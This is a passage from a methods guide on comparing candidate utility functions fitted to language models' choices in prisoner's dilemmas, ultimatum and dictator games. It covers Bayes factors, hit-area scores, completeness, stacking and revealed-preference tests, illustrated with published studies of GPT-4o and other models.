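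The integral rarely has an exact solution. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, a study of how people learn from advice, approximates the integral's logarithm with a lower bound called the negative free energy. BIC gives a rougher approximation, in which half the difference between two candidates' BICs is roughly the logarithm of their Bayes factor. When the penalty is compared with total payoff, that logarithm is about 52, which implies odds far more extreme than anyone should believe if both candidates may be wrong.

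The choice of prior can decide a close comparison. In the example, the penalty and inequity aversion make identical predictions whenever ξ = 4β. If the prior for β is uniform from 0 to 1 and the prior for ξ is uniform from 0 to 4, the two candidates are equivalent and the Bayes factor is 1. If the prior for ξ instead runs from 0 to 10, more of it falls on penalties that fit badly, and the Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favour of inequity aversion. With a prior from 0 to 100, the Bayes factor is about 25. Both candidates can fit the choices equally well, so the whole difference comes from how large the investigator thought the penalty might be.

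Priors need more care when computing a Bayes factor than when estimating a parameter. When the choices are informative, increasing the width of the prior on ξ from 10 to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the marginal likelihood by ten. One remedy is to simulate choices from each candidate's prior and adjust the priors until the predicted cooperation rates cover about the same range. The investigator should also report the Bayes factor under several reasonable priors.

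### Held-out log-likelihood

An investigator can also fit the candidates to some of the choices and score them on the rest. This method needs no penalty for parameters, because a candidate that has fitted noise in the first set will predict the second set badly.

The result depends on which data the investigator holds out. Suppose the investigator fits the example's candidates to 80 of the 100 answers after each opening move and scores them on the other 20. The penalty and inequity aversion still tie, because the held-out answers come from the same two scenarios. Holding out random answers only tests how well a candidate predicts more answers to the questions it was fitted to.

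Leaving out a whole scenario is a harder test. Suppose the model also plays the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2.8 and 2.5, and cooperates 88 times out of 100 when the other player has cooperated. With the parameters fitted to the first game, the penalty candidate predicts 90% cooperation and gets a held-out log-likelihood of −36.9. Inequity aversion with α = 0 predicts 49% and gets −71.0.

When there are many scenarios, the investigator can leave out each in turn, refit the candidates to the rest, and add up the held-out scores. All versions of a scenario should stay together, as with the bootstrap, so that the candidates are not fitted to near-copies of the choices they have to predict. Leaving out a whole game is a stricter test, because it shows whether the same parameters predict choices when the strategic situation changes. Abels and colleagues used both kinds of test.

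A common alternative is the leave-one-out information criterion, which estimates how well a candidate would predict each choice after being fitted to all the others, without refitting it each time. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare explanations of how language models anticipate an opponent's moves. For comparing objectives, it has the same limitation as leaving out random answers, because other answers to the same scenario remain in the fit.

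### Hit rate minus the share of outcomes allowed

A simpler approach is to count the choices that each candidate predicts correctly, but this can give a very different impression from the likelihood. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compared five models of risky choice on language models' decisions. In one dataset, expected utility predicted 71.9% of the choices correctly, but its log-likelihood was only 0.4% better than the baseline's. That can happen when a language model occasionally chooses an option with much lower expected utility. Those few choices lower the estimated precision, which moves the predicted probabilities toward 50%, but a prediction only slightly above 50% still counts as correct.

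Counting hits also favours candidates that permit almost anything. Reinhard Selten and W. Krischker proposed a correction in 1983:

score = hit rate − hit area

A candidate's hit rate is the share of observations compatible with it, and its hit area is the share of all possible outcomes it allows. The score is the hit rate minus the hit area. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the candidate does than its permissiveness alone would explain. If a candidate objective makes the player indifferent between all outcomes, it allows every outcome, so its hit rate and hit area are both 1 and its score is zero.

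Selten later showed that this subtraction follows from four requirements, as Miettinen and colleagues explain. A higher hit rate must raise the score, and a larger hit area must lower it. A theory that allows everything must score the same as one that allows nothing. The score for two combined experiments must be a weighted average of their separate scores. Apart from changes of scale, the difference between hit rate and hit area is the only measure that meets all four requirements.

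The score needs no noise model, which makes it easy to interpret. But it counts a near miss and a serious mistake the same, and it has no direct penalty for free parameters.

### Six utility functions for 96 people

Miettinen and colleagues applied several of these criteria to the same choices, and the best-scoring objective depended on the criterion. Before learning their role in the 50/30/10/5 game, the 96 students chose a first move and a response to each possible first move. They also estimated how often others would cooperate in response to each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates. As second movers, 45 always defected, 36 cooperated only after cooperation, nine always cooperated, and six did the opposite of the first mover.

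A student counted as a hit if all three choices were optimal given that student's stated beliefs. For a selfish student, both responses must be defection. Cooperating first is optimal if

30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) ≥ 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the cooperation rates the student expects after cooperation and after defection. This simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/5 + (8/5)*q*. Only 27 students met these conditions.

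The other utility functions have free parameters. Miettinen and colleagues first let these differ between eight groups, one for each possible combination of the three choices. They then used four groups, based only on second-mover responses. The table shows the results, with the hit area calculated from the other two four-group figures.

| Utility function | Hit rate, eight groups | Hit rate, four groups | Hit area, four groups | Score, four groups |
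|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 28% | 28% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 44% | 40% | 38% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | 60% | 53% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Social welfare | 82% | 76% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 76% | 50% | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 70% | 37% | 0.33 |

Reciprocity and *homo moralis* lead on the eight-group hit rate, but only *homo moralis* leads on the four-group score. The hit areas explain the difference. Selfishness allows one of the four response patterns and, for any given beliefs, one of the two first moves (apart from ties), so it allows one outcome in eight. Inequity aversion allows two response patterns. Social welfare and reciprocity allow all four, so they can only be wrong about the first move, and random choices would satisfy them half the time.

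Even this ranking depends on the grouping. With eight groups, subtracting the published hit areas from the hit rates puts social welfare first, at 0.38, and *homo moralis* fourth, at 0.28. Miettinen and colleagues had chosen the eight-group parameters to maximise the hit rate, without giving full weight to the hit area, so they didn't rank the utility functions this way.

They also fitted each utility function with the logit rule, once with a single set of parameters for all students and once with four sets.

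| Utility function | AIC, one group | BIC, one group | AIC, four groups | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 389 | 393 | 316 | 316 |
| Altruism | 391 | 398 | 309 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 350 | 361 | 234 | 263 |
| Social welfare | 360 | 371 | 179 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 362 | 377 | 174 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 391 | 398 | 274 | 289 |

When the students are treated as one group, inequity aversion has the best AIC and BIC. No single κ suits both the students who always defected and those who returned cooperation, so the best common value for *Homo moralis* is zero, which makes it selfishness with an extra parameter. The same happens to altruism, and the two tie for last. Random guessing would score 399 on both criteria, only slightly worse than selfishness.

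Inequity aversion beats social welfare largely because the social-welfare candidate doesn't allow a negative weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead. Its estimate of that weight stopped at zero. Of the 96 students, 81 responded to defection by defecting, and envy makes that response more attractive. Miettinen and colleagues also fitted inequity aversion without requiring envy to be at least as large as guilt. The estimates became α = 0.18 and β = 0.44, and both scores improved slightly.

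Reciprocity's one-group score is less certain because the published figures are inconsistent. With the reported weight of −1.91 on a first mover who defects and the reported precision of 0.084, a student would cooperate with a defector about once in 2,000 times, yet 15 of the 96 did so. Adding a weight of about −0.14 on defectors to the published social-welfare fit raises the log-likelihood by 6.6. That would give reciprocity an AIC of about 349 and a BIC of about 363, close to inequity aversion's scores. The original search may have stopped before reaching the best-fitting values.

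With four groups, social welfare has the best BIC and reciprocity the best AIC. Reciprocity fits slightly better but has one more parameter in each group, and BIC penalises these four extra parameters more heavily than AIC does. Inequity aversion scores worse because it can't explain why anyone would cooperate with a defector. For the nine students who always cooperated, its estimated precision was zero.

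The four-group scores are too favorable to every candidate that can produce all the response patterns, because Miettinen and colleagues sorted students by their responses and then scored the candidates partly on those same responses. Neither AIC nor BIC accounts for the information in the group labels. The gaps between the AIC and BIC scores also imply that the researchers counted the preference parameters but not the four precisions, although adding the precisions wouldn't change the ranking. Grouping a language model's answers by prompt, which the investigator knows in advance, avoids the larger problem of sorting and scoring on the same responses.

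### When there are many subjects

If the investigator fits several language models, or several personas of one model, as separate subjects, they then have to combine the results. The simplest method multiplies the subjects' Bayes factors to get a group Bayes factor, which assumes that the same candidate is right for every subject. Stephan, Penny and colleagues objected in *Bayesian model selection for group studies* (2009) that this ignores differences between subjects and gives outliers too much influence.

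Suppose nine subjects each favour candidate A by a log Bayes factor of 1, and a tenth favours candidate B by 20. The group Bayes factor then favours B by e¹¹, or about 60,000 to 1, even though nine of the ten subjects favour A.

Stephan and colleagues instead treat each subject's candidate as a random draw from a population in which each candidate has an unknown share. Like the mixture of types described earlier, their method averages over the candidates, weighted by their shares. But it starts with a prior over the shares, such as one that makes every share of A from 0 to 100% equally plausible, and produces a posterior over them.

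In practice, the calculation uses an iterative approximation. *VBA* describes a software toolbox for these methods that also returns the probability of each candidate for each subject.

In the example, A's expected share is 74%, and its *exceedance probability* (the probability that it is the most common candidate) is 91%. The tenth subject now counts as one person who almost certainly follows B, however extreme that person's Bayes factor is.

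An exceedance probability can still be high when the differences between shares are due to chance. Lionel Rigoux and colleagues therefore introduced the Bayesian omnibus risk in *Bayesian model selection for group studies — Revisited* (2014). It is the posterior probability that all the candidates are equally common. The *protected exceedance probability* allows for this possibility:

exceedance probability × (1 − omnibus risk) + omnibus risk / number of candidates

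In the example, the omnibus risk is 42% and A's protected exceedance probability is 74%. Ten subjects with mostly weak preferences are not enough to be confident that A is more common.

The method takes log marginal likelihoods as inputs, though researchers often substitute −BIC/2. Some use held-out scores instead, but *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) notes that these aren't marginal likelihoods and treats the resulting protected exceedance probability as descriptive.

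A larger difficulty with language models is deciding what population the subjects represent. Okada and colleagues created 800 agents from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using three personas (risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking). Each agent made 120 choices alone and 60 with a partner. The "other-regarding" model, in which the agent gives some weight to the choice it expects from its partner, had the best BIC for 53% of agents. As with repeated answers to one scenario, adding agents would make the estimate for these three prompts more precise but would not show how a fourth persona or another language model would choose.

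The winning model's name can also mislead. Okada and colleagues allowed the weight on the partner to be negative. A negative weight means that the agent moves away from the partner's expected choice. The estimated weight was zero or negative for 42% of agents, so a good fit for the "other-regarding" formula doesn't always indicate concern for the partner.

When the subjects are nearly identical, a trivial advantage can look decisive. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 agents play a version of rock-paper-scissors and compared six explanations of the agents' reasoning. One had a protected exceedance probability of 1.00. A more complicated explanation fitted the choices equally well, with no significant difference in log-likelihood across 188 simulated participants, but lost because of the penalty for complexity. If the same small penalty applies to every copy, the method gives a probability near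 1 that the simpler explanation is more common. In another game, agents using the same model and prompt varied so little that Sohail and colleagues considered relationships between parameters and behaviour interpretable only for humans.

With only a few language models, reporting each candidate's score for each model is usually clearer than estimating each candidate's share of a population. Models from one company may also share training data and methods, so they are not a random sample of language models. Estimating shares makes more sense with many different models, or with personas drawn from a defined population of users.

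### Comparisons on language models

No published study seems to score selfish, total-payoff, rule-following, inequity-averse and reciprocal candidates against one another on a language model's choices. Lu and colleagues fitted a single utility function, and Abels and colleagues compared versions of one general model. Neither study included a norm penalty.

The closest study, *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same game that Miettinen and colleagues used. Each model answered 200 times, and each answer contained all three choices and both beliefs. Bauer and colleagues compared the hit rates of selfishness and social welfare, letting the social-welfare parameters differ between the eight combinations of choices.

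| | Selfish | Social welfare | Social welfare, minus rate for random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 84.5% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 | 2.5% | 97% | 24.5 points |
| Human subjects | 26% | 79.2% | 6.7 points |

The last column uses a check from a footnote in Bauer and colleagues' paper. They generated 200 sets of random choices and beliefs, and the social-welfare candidate was compatible with 72.5% of them. Most of its success therefore comes from being compatible with so many combinations of choices and beliefs. They describe its higher compatibility with real data than with random data as statistically significant for both people and models, but the gap for the 96 people is 6.7 points, which is within the range of chance.

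They conclude that GPT aims to maximise social welfare, together with some concern for itself. But they compared this objective with only one alternative, which predicted that the models would defect in response to both opening moves, and the models almost never did. They didn't test total payoff, which has no free parameters and predicts cooperation in all three situations. GPT-4 cooperated in all three 63.5% of the time. Random choices would match that prediction one time in eight, so total payoff beats chance by 51 percentage points, about twice the margin for social welfare. For GPT-3.5, which cooperated in all three only 3% of the time, total payoff does worse than chance. Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025), in *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, again found that a model of fairness and efficiency fitted the choices of a later version, GPT-4 Turbo.

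Comparing only familiar candidates also can't show whether an untested formula would fit better. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) ranked 526 social-preference utility functions by BIC. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion came 292nd, 2,118 points behind the top formula, and none of the well-known formulas was near the top. With so many candidates, the top formula may owe part of its lead to luck, and BIC doesn't penalise the number of formulas tried. Scoring the leading formulas on games left out of the search would remove the advantage due to luck.

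## What to do when every candidate fits poorly

AIC, BIC, Bayes factors and held-out scores compare candidates with one another, so one candidate comes first even when none of them describes the choices well. To find out whether the top candidate fits well, the investigator has to compare it with something besides the other candidates.

### A floor and a ceiling

Random choice is the floor, because a candidate that predicts no better than chance explains nothing. The ceiling is the best possible fit described earlier, in which the investigator sets each scenario's probability to the frequency observed there.

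Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the share of this gap that a theory closes its *completeness*. They measure it with prediction errors, but it works equally well with log-likelihoods:

completeness = (candidate − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, suppose a language model moves second and copies the first mover's choice in 90% of its answers, whatever the payoffs. It answers 100 times after each opening move in the 4/3/1/0 game and in the 4/3/2.8/2.5 game.

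| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (floor) | −277.3 | 0% |
| Selfish | −277.3 | 0% |
| Total payoff | −277.3 | 0% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0 | −181.1 | 65% |
| Own payoff with penalty | −143.0 | 91% |
| Fixed rule with one error rate | −130.0 | 100% |
| Observed frequencies (ceiling) | −130.0 | 100% |

If the investigator had tried only the selfish, total-payoff and inequity-averse candidates, inequity aversion would have won by 96 units of log-likelihood. Every score in the previous section would call that overwhelming, yet this player doesn't care about inequality at all. (Freeing α raises the 65% to 88%, but only as envy and guilt grow without limit.)

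A model's accuracy can make it look better or worse than it is unless we also know the best accuracy possible. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how many steps ahead people reason in unfamiliar games with three actions. They measured its completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over random guessing that it achieved. The model did about equally well in two sets of games, with completeness of 68% and 67%, although it predicted the wrong action 49% of the time in the first set and 44% in the second. The second set was easier to predict, since the best possible predictions were wrong 34% of the time there and 41% in the first. In a third set, where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent choosing at random, the model was wrong 28% of the time and 97% complete.

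The ceiling is reliable only if each scenario has many answers. With few answers, the observed frequencies partly reflect chance, so the investigator should calculate them from some of the answers and score them on the rest. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to every scenario ensures that no answer gets a probability of zero. If there are many scenarios but only one or two answers to each, the investigator can repeat a subset of the scenarios, or use a flexible machine-learning model as the ceiling, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests.

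A formula can also have high completeness because it would fit almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, which measures how badly a formula fits made-up behaviour. The random choices and beliefs that Bauer and colleagues generated served a similar purpose.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scores theories of risky choice without fitting them to the data, using parameter values that earlier literature considers plausible. Without fitting, prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, achieved 66% of the completeness it had after fitting. A theory based on aversion to disappointment achieved only 3%, so nearly all of its success came from fitting. An investigator could test a candidate similarly, using parameters estimated from a different set of games.

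### Where the predictions go wrong

Completeness is a single number, so it doesn't show which choices a candidate gets wrong. To find them, the investigator compares the candidate's predictions with the observed rates in each scenario. The table shows this comparison for the rule-following player.

| Choice | Observed | Inequity aversion, α = 0 | Own payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3/1/0: cooperates after cooperation | 90% | 99% | 90% |
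| 4/3/1/0: defects after defection | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| 4/3/2.8/2.5: cooperates after cooperation | 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 4/3/2.8/2.5: defects after defection | 90% | 62% | 71% |

To check whether chance could explain a candidate's poor fit, the investigator simulates many records from the fitted candidate, each with as many answers as the real record. If the candidate cooperates 66% of the time, about 95% of simulated records with 100 answers will have a cooperation rate between 57% and 75%. The observed rate of 90% is far outside that range.

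The misses also suggest why both candidates fit poorly. Their predictions change with the payoffs, but the player's choices don't. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* argues that failing to reproduce such a pattern in simulation can be a reason to reject a candidate, whatever its score. *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*, a study of a card game used in psychology, also warns that the better-scoring model does not always reproduce the pattern of choices better.

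### GPT-4o's insensitivity to payoffs

The choices Lu and colleagues collected from GPT-4o look much like the rule-following player's. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the human subjects cooperated as first movers in the six sequential prisoner's dilemmas. The second column gives a first mover's expected gain in points from cooperating instead of defecting, calculated from GPT-4o's average predictions of the second mover's reply.

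| Payoffs (T/R/P/S) | Expected gain from cooperating | GPT-4o cooperates | Humans cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/45/15/10 | −7 | 94% | 18% |
| 90/55/20/10 | −1 | 98% | 24% |
| 90/65/25/10 | −1 | 94% | 29% |
| 90/75/30/10 | +6 | 98% | 30% |
| 80/65/25/20 | +7 | 100% | 35% |
| 80/75/30/20 | +10 | 98% | 43% |

A selfish player with these beliefs would defect in the first three games and cooperate in the last three. Human cooperation more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while GPT-4o's stays between 94% and 100%. Seven of its nine defections came in the first three games, but chance could easily produce that split.

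GPT-4o's stated beliefs match its first moves no better than they match its replies. It predicted that 53% of other players would cooperate as first movers, but it cooperated 97% of the time in that role.

Lu and colleagues suggest the fixed rule "cooperate when possible". Taken literally, this rule would have GPT-4o cooperate with defectors, which it almost never did. A more exact version is to cooperate first and then copy the other player. If we treat each published rate as if it came from 50 answers, this version with a single error rate closes 97% of the gap between floor and ceiling for the second-mover choices. Inequity aversion closes about 98.5% of the gap with three parameters, and selfishness and total payoff close none of it.

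Inequity aversion has an AIC about 9 points lower than the rule's, but their BICs are about equal if each answer counts as an observation. The evidence for inequity aversion comes mostly from nine unusual answers. GPT-4o defected on a cooperator five times in the game with R = 45, where cooperating means giving up the most points, and cooperated with a defector four times in a game where doing so means giving up only 5. GPT-4o may therefore respond slightly to payoffs, but the data are too uniform to establish this.

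New payoffs would separate the two explanations better. In the earlier example with T = 100, R = 50, P = 45 and S = 40, the fitted guilt predicts defection against a cooperator, while the rule still predicts about 98% cooperation.

Neither a rule of always accepting nor the fitted utility function explains GPT-4o's choices in the ultimatum game well. The rule can't explain why GPT-4o accepted a 15-point offer 54% of the time and every larger offer at least 96% of the time. The utility function can, but it fails on proposals. With GPT-4o's average beliefs, it implies that GPT-4o should propose the 85-to-15 split instead of an equal one less than once in 2,000 answers, but GPT-4o did so in 8% of them. The logit rule makes choosing options with much lower utility very unlikely, so the noise model needs at least a lapse rate.

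### Pseudo-true values

Lu and colleagues call their estimates *pseudo-true values* because the games offered limited strategic variation and GPT-4o's answers were very uniform. When no parameter value would make a model correct, the pseudo-true value is the one that brings the model closest to the data, and maximum likelihood estimates approach it as the number of observations grows.

A pseudo-true value depends on which games the investigator chose, and the rule-following player shows how much. Fitting inequity aversion with α = 0 to its choices gives these results:

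| Games used in the fit | Guilt, β | Precision, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3/1/0 only | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 4/3/2.8/2.5 only | 0.87 | 7.3 |
| Both | 0.94 | 1.6 |

The player behaves identically in both games, and each separate fit reproduces its choices exactly. An investigator who ran only one game would find 100% completeness and could report a guilt of 0.50 or 0.87, depending on the game, with a small standard error. Estimates that change this much between sets of games are a sign that the formula is wrong. Comparing GPT-4o's β of 0.61 with the human 0.24 is reasonable as a summary of those 18 scenarios, but there is little reason to expect 0.61 in others.

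### Why model probabilities become overconfident

An investigator can use Bayes factors to calculate the probability that each candidate is correct, assuming that one of them is. If all of them are wrong, these probabilities can be unjustifiably close to 0 or 1.

In work on evolutionary trees, Yang and Zhu (2018, *The good, the bad, and the ugly*) noticed that a comparison can strongly favour one of two equally wrong models, and they explain this with a fair coin. Suppose a model cooperates half the time in a game, while one candidate predicts 40% and the other 60%. The candidates are equally wrong, but their probabilities need not stay near 50% each. Every cooperative answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% candidate by 1.5, and every defection divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, 506 cooperative answers and 494 defections bring them to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

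Each answer moves the log odds up or down by chance. The log odds tend to drift further from zero as answers accumulate, but the value needed for 99% confidence stays the same. Yang and Zhu calculate that chance will give one candidate or the other a probability above 99% in about 73% of records with 1,000 observations, and in more than 99% of records with a million.

If one candidate is slightly less wrong, it eventually gets nearly all the probability, but this can take thousands of observations. When the candidates predict 42% and 60%, the 42% candidate is closer to the truth, but about 15% of records with 1,000 observations give the 60% candidate a probability above 99%. That share stays above 1% until there are over 11,000 observations. As Yang and Zhu put it, the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem doesn't arise when both candidates err in the same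 direction, as with predictions of 40% and 42%.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) found the same overconfidence in well-known applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where other measures showed little difference between the models. Having many candidates increases the chance that a bad one wins. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case with infinitely many models in which the probability stays on bad models forever, though it keeps moving from one to another. The problem is easy to run into with language models because an investigator can cheaply collect thousands of answers.

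### Stacking and whole-game tests

*Stacking* combines the candidates' predictions instead of choosing between them. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it when the true process is not among the candidates. It takes three steps:

1. Predict each observation with each candidate, using a fit that left that observation out.
2. Average the candidates' predicted probabilities using a set of weights that add up to one.
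3. Find the weights that give the left-out observations the highest log-likelihood.

In the example with predictions of 40% and 60%, stacking gives each candidate a weight of about one half, so the combined prediction is close to the true 50%. If the true rate were 45%, the weights would approach three-quarters for the 40% candidate and one-quarter for the other, while the usual Bayesian probability of the 40% candidate would approach one. As with other held-out scores, the investigator should leave out whole scenarios in the first step.

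Stacking weights aren't probabilities that the candidates are true, and a weight of 30% on selfishness doesn't mean the model is selfish 30% of the time. Stacking also can't help if every candidate errs in the same direction. If the candidates predict 40% and 60% and the true rate is 90%, the best combination still predicts only 60%.

Holding out a whole game is more informative if the comparison includes the floor and ceiling. Inequity aversion fits the rule-following player's choices perfectly in the 4/3/1/0 game. With the parameters fitted there, its log-likelihood for the 200 choices in the 4/3/2.8/2.5 game is −143.3, which is worse than the coin toss at −138.6. If a rival scored even lower, inequity aversion would win the held-out comparison despite predicting worse than chance.

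### Could any utility function fit?

When every candidate fits poorly, the right utility function may be missing from the list, or the choices may be too inconsistent for any utility function to fit. Revealed-preference tests help distinguish these cases because they don't assume a particular utility function.

For example, suppose a model plays the dictator in two tasks, dividing 12 tokens between itself and another player. In task A, each token is worth 1 point if kept and 2 if given away. In task B, each is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if given away. The model chooses 10 points for itself and 4 for the other player in task A, but 4 for itself and 10 for the other player in task B. In each task, the payoffs it chose in the other task would have required only 9 tokens, leaving 3 to raise both players' payoffs. A player who prefers higher payoffs for both could not consistently make both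 choices.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including longer chains of them. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets like these satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all. The critical cost efficiency index is a common measure of how badly choices violate the axiom. It is the share of each budget that remains after shrinking all the budgets by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. The index is 1 for consistent choices and 9/12, or 0.75, in the example.

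Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied this test to 39 language models in October 2024. The models rated five moral statements from 0 to 5. One statement concerned whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model completed one unrestricted round, then 160 rounds in which it had to choose from 100 randomly drawn combinations of ratings. Each round's combinations satisfied a constraint that worked like a budget, so moving one rating in a given direction limited how far the others could move. Seror then compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same lists.

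Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of their random records, and two of these, a Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, were more consistent than over 99%. No model was fully consistent, and the highest index was only 0.417. GPT-4o scored 0.333, and about 30% of its random records scored at least as high.

If all 39 models chose at random, about two would pass at the 5% level, so seven passes are evidence that some models did not choose at random. Showing that a model has a stable utility function would take much stronger evidence. Seror also cautions that the low scores may understate consistency, since a model's preferred combination may not have been among the 100 options. Several models always chose "Option 1", which amounts to random choice because the options were in random order.

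Seror fitted a utility function to the seven models anyway, but acknowledged that their inconsistency limits its validity. The estimated ideal ratings all fell between 2.2 and 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Random choice would probably produce similar estimates, because the constraints started about equally often from each end of every scale. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that the models hold moderate moral views.

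Simpler tasks give very different results. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and that its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for human subjects. Those tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which left fewer opportunities for contradictions. The same paper reports a study by Wen in which assigning a model an expert persona made its choices substantially less consistent.

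Passing the test doesn't show that a model weighs payoffs. A model that always gives away half its tokens, whatever they are worth, passes perfectly, because its choices maximise *own* × *other*. A model that ranks outcomes consistently also may not act on that ranking elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the behaviour of seven recent models and the utilities fitted to them, even though those utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices between pairs of outcomes.

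### What to try, in order

The easiest explanation to check is a problem with the prompts. Ross and colleagues made each model calculate both players' earnings before fitting its ultimatum game choices, and three of nine models failed. The investigator should also check that the fit doesn't pool prompts that produce opposite behaviour. Missing instructions could also explain a poor fit, but they don't seem to explain GPT-4o's insensitivity to payoffs. When Lu and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates and showed no systematic response to payoffs.

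The next thing to check is the noise model. If a candidate predicts most scenarios well but scores badly because a few choices give up a lot of utility, adding lapses (occasional random choices) may be enough. If it fits only when λ takes a very different value in each game, its utility function is probably wrong.

The investigator should then add simple rules that ignore the size of the payoffs, such as always cooperating, copying the other player, splitting equally or choosing the first option. The only parameter to fit for each rule is an error rate. The investigator can also add a bias towards a label or position to every utility function. If a simple rule predicts choices under new payoffs as well as the best utility function does, the utility function's extra parameters explain nothing more about the choices.

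Mixtures are worth trying if the model seems to switch between approaches and the investigator has several choices from each conversation. For example, a model that follows a cooperative rule in half its conversations and acts selfishly in the rest will cooperate with cooperators about half the time, whatever the payoffs. In many games, a single logit player can match this only by choosing almost at random.

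The investigator should try these steps before inventing a new motive. The prediction errors in each scenario can suggest one. For instance, if the errors occur mainly when the partner is another AI, the weight on the partner's payoff could depend on who the partner is. But a term designed to explain particular errors will nearly always reduce them, so the new formula should be tested on fresh choices. The investigator should settle the formula and write down its predictions for games with new payoffs before collecting those choices.

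If the new formula fails too, the investigator should report that no candidate describes the choices, and give the floor, the ceiling, each candidate's completeness and the observed rates in every scenario. In the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated first and copied the other player, with little response to the payoffs tested. That plain description is more informative than a list of parameters.

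## Testing the winning model on new games and on models trained to known objectives

Holding out a whole game shows whether a candidate objective that fits well also predicts choices under new rules. Another check uses a model trained on a known objective. The investigator runs the whole analysis as if that objective were unknown, then sees whether the result matches it.

Testing the analysis on a model trained to a known objective is like a recovery test, but a failure is harder to interpret. A simulated player follows its candidate objective exactly, so a failed recovery points to a problem with the games or the analysis. A language model may have learned something other than the objective it was rewarded for, in which case the analysis can describe the model correctly and still not recover that objective.

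### Carrying a fit from one game to another

Parameters can transfer only if the utility function uses quantities that exist in both games. A penalty for defecting on a cooperator, for example, has no meaning in a dictator game. Abels and colleagues therefore described every outcome of their three games by the same four quantities: the model's own tokens, its partner's tokens, the gap between them, and an environmental score. Their transfer test has three steps:

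1. Fit the preferences, noise and planning parameters in one game.
2. Recalculate the value of every action under the rules of another game.
3. Turn those values into probabilities with the same parameters, and score them on the second game's choices without refitting anything.

The three language models (Gemma, Muse and Qwen) each played all three games under 25 prompts. The control prompt gave no instructions about what to value. The other 24 described personas, which might care only about money, only about the environment, or about several things equally. Some disliked inequality and others wanted more of it. Those that valued money could value their own, their partner's or both. Under each prompt, each model played 100 scenarios of each game ten times and another 400 once.

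### One-shot tasks and games gave different preferences

Before testing transfer between games, Abels and colleagues asked whether standard preference tests would have given the same estimates. They gave the models 15 tests, ten of them established in research on people. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and supporting an environmental cause.

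With the control prompt, all three models put about equal weight on their own and the recipient's payoff in these one-shot tasks, but almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games. The environmental weight was also high in the one-shot tasks and much lower in the games. Dislike of inequality was close to zero in both.

The difference between the two sets of estimates is large enough to reverse a prediction. Suppose that in the last round of a public goods game, each token the model contributes returns 0.7 tokens to it and gives its partner 0.8. The model then loses 0.3 tokens for each one it contributes. It should contribute everything if it puts more than 27% of the total weight on its partner's payoff, and nothing if it puts less. The two sets of estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

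The experiment doesn't show why the estimates differ. The recipient in a one-shot task is passive, while the partner in a game makes choices by a rule stated in the prompt. Tokens given to "the environment" in the one-shot tasks went to a non-profit organisation or paid to retire emission permits, but in the games they changed an abstract score, so a model could reasonably care more about the environment in the one-shot tasks. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the outcomes are presented, which would test whether the games' complexity is responsible. Until someone does this, investigators who want to predict play in games should estimate preferences from games.

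### Estimates for models with instructions

Persona prompts provide a partial test with known objectives, because the investigator knows which objective each prompt specified but not whether the model adopted it. Across the personas, the correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the shared-loss game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the shared-resource game and 0.83 in the one-shot tasks. The table compares some of the instructed weights with the average estimates.

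| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from one-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoffs: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Material payoffs: 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material payoffs: 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material payoffs: 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Partner's share of the material weight: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Partner's share of the material weight: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
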